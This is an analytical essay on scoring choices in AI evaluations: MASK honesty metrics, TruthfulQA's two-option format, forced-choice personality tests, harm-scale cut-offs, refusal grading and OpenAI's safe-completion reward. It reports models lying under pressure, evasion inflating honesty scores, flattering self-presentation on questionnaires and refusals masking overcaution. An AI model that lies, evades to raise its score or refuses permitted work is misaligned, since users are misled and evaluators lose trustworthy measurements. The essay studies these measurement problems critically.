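Let H be the share of examples with an honest answer, L the share with a lie, E the share with an evasive answer and N the share with no belief. There are at least three ways to score honesty:

- Explicit honesty = H
- Honesty score = 1 − L = H + E + N
- Normalized honesty score = 1 − L / (1 − N)

A model with H = 30%, L = 30%, E = 20% and N = 20% scores 30%, 70% or 62.5%. MASK's main measure is the second, so both evasion and ignorance raise a model's score. The first two columns below come from Ren and colleagues' results, and the others follow from them:

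| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Honest share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B lied less than any other model in the full results, but it also gave the fewest honest answers. It usually evaded the question or had no stable belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over three times as many honest answers but received a lower honesty score.

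The coding also affects the paper's best-known finding, that larger models are not more honest. Across 27 models, the honesty score fell as training compute rose, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Part of this correlation came from small models that had no belief to contradict, and it weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded those cases. In a stricter version that ran each pressure prompt ten times, there was no correlation once those cases were excluded. The results therefore don't suggest that scale makes models more honest, but the evidence that it makes them less honest is weaker than the original correlation suggests.

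A model that evades every question gets a perfect honesty score on MASK. In a discussion of their forum post *The MASK Benchmark*, the benchmark's creators defended this on the grounds that such a model never asserts a falsehood, but acknowledged that the benchmark also counts lies of omission as evasion, even though those can mislead a user.

### Later MASK scores

Newer models have much higher scores. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, lists a top honesty score of 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.7%. Scale Labs reports that evasive replies and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of cases across models. If that range holds for the top model, subtracting it from 96.3% leaves explicitly honest answers in only 61% to 71% of cases.

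Descriptions of the score can obscure the fact that it includes evasion and missing beliefs. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes it as the share of pressured prompts that a model answers truthfully. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) calls it the fraction of honest answers, and reports that altering Llama 3.3 70B's activations raised it from 53.6% to 81.2%. In Ren and colleagues' results, the unaltered model avoided lying 55.1% of the time but was explicitly honest only 24.7% of the time. The 53.6% therefore almost certainly includes evasion and missing beliefs, and some of the improvement may come from more evasion.

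The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is clearer. It says that evasions and unknown beliefs count as honest, and also gives a normalized score. The model it assesses scored about 45%, compared with 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

Evaluators must also decide whether a false statement made in an assigned role is a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20, using a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then gives 0.67%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90%, but both use "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Because the grading changed, these figures can't show how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% reflects a more honest model.

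Excluding obvious role-play makes sense if nobody would be deceived, but a model that writes a false press release as a spokesperson could still deceive the public. The result therefore depends on how the grader applies "obviously".

MASK can also miss lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared MASK's labels with those of a language model that was given the whole conversation. Agreement was low, and the model often flagged lies in replies that MASK labeled honest. One possible reason is that MASK checks only one fact per example, so a reply can be consistent with that fact but false about something else. According to the study, this is less serious when researchers use MASK for its original purpose of comparing models' overall tendency to lie than when they use it to label individual replies.

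### TruthfulQA's move to two options

People also often treat TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions that Dai and Wang used, as a measure of honesty. Ren and colleagues object that such tests mostly measure accuracy, because a model may believe the misconception it repeats.

TruthfulQA was originally intended for open answers, and included many paraphrases of the wrong answers to help graders recognize them. Its multiple-choice version used these paraphrases as options, with one right answer and four or five wrong ones. This version was designed to compare the probabilities a model assigned to each answer separately, but testers increasingly showed models the whole list and asked them to pick one.

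Answer options that paraphrase each other make a multiple-choice question easier to guess. Suppose a question has five options, and three of the four wrong ones express the same misconception in different words. Since only one option can be right, a model can rule out all three without knowing anything about the subject. Guessing between the remaining two gives it a 50% chance of being right instead of 20%.

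The creators replaced the list with two options, the right answer and one wrong answer. They chose each wrong answer by hand to express the misconception the question was about, and matched its length and form to the right answer where possible. Nearly all models scored higher in the new format, though the scores were very similar overall. The creators concluded that models had not benefited much from the shortcut, because a capable model that used it should have done better with the longer list.

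This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't account for guessing. A model that scores 80% in both formats has a corrected score of 60% with two options and 75% with five. The longer list could therefore have helped somewhat even though the raw scores are similar. The correction isn't decisive either, because TruthfulQA's wrong answers are deliberately tempting.

The new format would be better even if no model had used the shortcut. A choice between the truth and one misconception is easy to interpret, and later models can't improve their scores by spotting paraphrases. Two well-chosen options are better here than five or six carelessly chosen ones, but random guessing succeeds more often, so the test needs more questions to distinguish between similar models.

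### Questionnaires about character

Researchers also give models personality questionnaires, which have no right answers. Most use Likert scales, on which a respondent rates each statement separately. A respondent who wants to make a good impression can agree strongly with "I keep my promises", "I work hard" and every other flattering statement. Psychologists call this *socially desirable responding*.

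In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent chooses which of several statements describes them best. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) compared this format with Likert ratings on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Forced choice showed the differences between models more clearly, and its results depended less on temperature. Neither result shows that the personality scores were more accurate, and forced choice can't prevent flattering answers if one statement is much more flattering than the others.

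Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, dealt with that problem by pairing statements that were about equally desirable. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability on a nine-point scale, then formed 30 pairs with an average difference of only 0.03 points. The two statements in each pair concerned different Big Five traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience.

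#### Comparing statements by degree

Okada and colleagues used *graded forced choice*, in which the model rates each pair of statements from 1 (the left is much more accurate) to 7 (the right is much more accurate). An ordinary forced choice would record only which statement the model chose.

The scoring treats each statement as having a strength u, which depends on the respondent's level of the trait and on how closely the statement reflects it. The answer depends on the difference:

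preference = (u_right − u_left) / √2

Six thresholds divide this preference into the seven possible answers. If a wish to impress adds the same amount, d, to both u_left and u_right, it cancels out of the difference: (u_right + d) − (u_left + d) = u_right − u_left. This is why the statements in a pair need to be equally desirable.

Adding up the choices would cause a different problem, because each pair would add a fixed number of points to the total and a respondent could score higher on one trait only by scoring lower on another. Two respondents whose conscientiousness exceeded their agreeableness by the same amount would look the same, even if one was much higher on both traits. The statistical model avoids this by estimating each trait level from all the comparisons together.

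#### Honest and flattering answers

Okada and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered as 50 invented people with known personality profiles, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. The effect size for a trait is:

d = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

Here a shift is the change in one invented person's score between the two instructions, with a positive sign for a more desirable score. With nine models and five traits, there were 45 effect sizes for each format:

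| | Likert | Graded forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Statistically significant shifts | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Typical effect size for a model | Above 0.5 | 0.5 or lower |
| Correlation with the known profiles | Often higher | Mostly 0.50 or higher |

Okada and colleagues treat effects up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a format that produces effects above 0.5. The shifts on the Likert scale were about as large as those in studies that asked people to fake their answers. Graded forced choice reduced the shifts for every model, though some models still shifted noticeably.

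The different number of answers complicates the comparison. Fewer answers make scores noisier, which could explain some of the loss in recovering the known profiles. Noise can also lower the effect size by increasing the standard deviation. An average shift of 1 gives an effect size of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.5 if it is 2. Noise isn't the whole explanation, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved much less under graded forced choice.

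Okada and colleagues recommend graded forced choice for audits, where a model might present itself favourably, but think a Likert scale may be better for recovering a known profile under honest conditions. Their experiment measures how easily an instruction changes the answers, not how often models present themselves favourably without one. It also gives little evidence about the models' own tendencies, since they were playing assigned personas.

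### Where a harm scale becomes "unsafe"

Safety testers often have a person or model grade replies for harm, then report the share above a cut-off as "unsafe". Suppose two models each give 100 replies, graded from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Model C gets 60 ones, 20 twos, 10 threes, 6 fours and 4 fives. Model D gets 80 ones and 20 fives.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if graded 2 or higher | 40% | 20% |
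| Unsafe if graded 3 or higher | 20% | 20% |
| Unsafe if graded 4 or higher | 10% | 20% |
| Unsafe if graded 5 | 4% | 20% |
| Average grade | 1.74 | 1.80 |

Depending on the cut-off, model C looks twice as dangerous as model D, equally dangerous, or a fifth as dangerous. The average grade doesn't show that model D gives five times as many very harmful replies. Reporting the full distribution takes only five numbers and shows all of these differences.

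The cut-off matters in real tests too. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which also graded harm from 1 to 5, the average harm rate of seven models was 74.5% with a cut-off of 3 and 59.5% with a cut-off of 4. Two small Llama models accounted for most of the drop because they wrote more borderline replies. Four of the other five still had rates between 59% and 77% with a cut-off of 4.

The same cut-off can also mean different things in different studies. On the scale that *GradShield* (2026) uses, a reply can score 3 when the model accepts a questionable role but avoids any unsafe action. A cut-off of 3 would count that reply as harmful.

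### Refusals and degrees of harm

Counting refusals is simpler, but a refusal isn't the same as a safe reply. *GradShield* identifies refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" and "do not", so it would count a reply that begins "Do not worry, I can help" as a refusal. The study also grades how harmful each reply is, which can reveal such mistakes.

A low harm score can hide excessive caution when refusals count as harmless, which is the same problem as counting evasion as honesty. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) placed refusals in the lowest category of its harm scale, so Claude models scored low partly because they refused most often. The study recommends reporting refusals separately.

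Testers also disagree about how to grade a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that." *GradShield* gives a clear refusal its best grade. *Pragma-VL* (2026) gives a bare refusal 0 on a scale from −2 to 2, and only a refusal with a helpful explanation can get 2. xAI's test of replies to people at risk of self-harm counts a refusal as a failure if it doesn't direct the person to help. Grok 4.6 failed 0.84% of the time by that standard. These differences are partly justified, because someone in crisis needs more than a refusal, but they mean that "safe" means different things in different tests.

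Finer categories are useful only if graders can apply them consistently. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) distinguishes safe refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. But some replies give a warning and then answer, and whether these count as refusals depends on the grader. The study therefore combines the two safe categories for most of its metrics, but still measures unnecessary refusals separately.

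### OpenAI's safe completions

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that the choice between answering and refusing is too coarse for training as well. A question about biology or computer security may have a general answer that is safe and a detailed one that is dangerous. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. For GPT-5, it instead rewarded the safety and helpfulness of the reply:

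reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by answering the question or by explaining a refusal and offering alternatives. Here are some hypothetical scores for replies to a question that has only a partly safe answer:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
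| Safe general answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The safe general answer gets the highest reward. However, the reply with slightly too much detail gets more than the bare refusal, which it wouldn't if safety were scored as 0 or 1. Graded safety scores are therefore risky, because enough helpfulness can make up for a mild violation.

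Yuan and colleagues went back to a binary safety score when they evaluated the trained models. Graders had to label every reply, even borderline ones, as safe or unsafe, and they rated helpfulness from 1 to 4. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

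In the controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on questions with both good and bad possible uses, while safety was similar on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Across their experiments, Yuan and colleagues also report much greater helpfulness and, when models did fail, less severe violations, which a safe/unsafe label alone couldn't have shown.

The helpfulness average covers only safe replies, to avoid rewarding helpful but dangerous answers, so it has to be read together with the safety rate. Suppose a model gives excellent, safe answers, rated 4, to half the prompts and bare refusals, rated 1, to the rest. Its average helpfulness is 2.5. If it gave unsafe answers instead of refusing, its average would rise to 4 because the unsafe answers would be excluded.

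*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the line between answering and refusing but adds explanations and alternatives to the refusals. Refusals can therefore vary in quality even when the decision to refuse is binary.

### When any breach counts

A binary limit is right when even the mildest violation is unacceptable. For its most serious category of child-safety tests, xAI reports how often a model complied, which was 0.00% for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. An average harm grade would be a poor substitute because a single violation among many harmless replies could barely change it.

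Setting a low upper limit on the violation rate requires many tests. If 300 independent attempts produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 100 further attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation.

Ren and colleagues' stricter version of the MASK honesty benchmark runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts the example as a lie if the model lies even once. Under this rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. If each reply had an independent 26.6% chance of being a lie, the rate would have been about 95%, so the lies must be concentrated in certain prompts.

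A company may also use a pass/fail limit on a rate to decide whether to release a model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty on MASK and a week later announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use this coding model widely as a general assistant. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI describes that model's MASK result as an indicator for release "rather than a pass/fail result".
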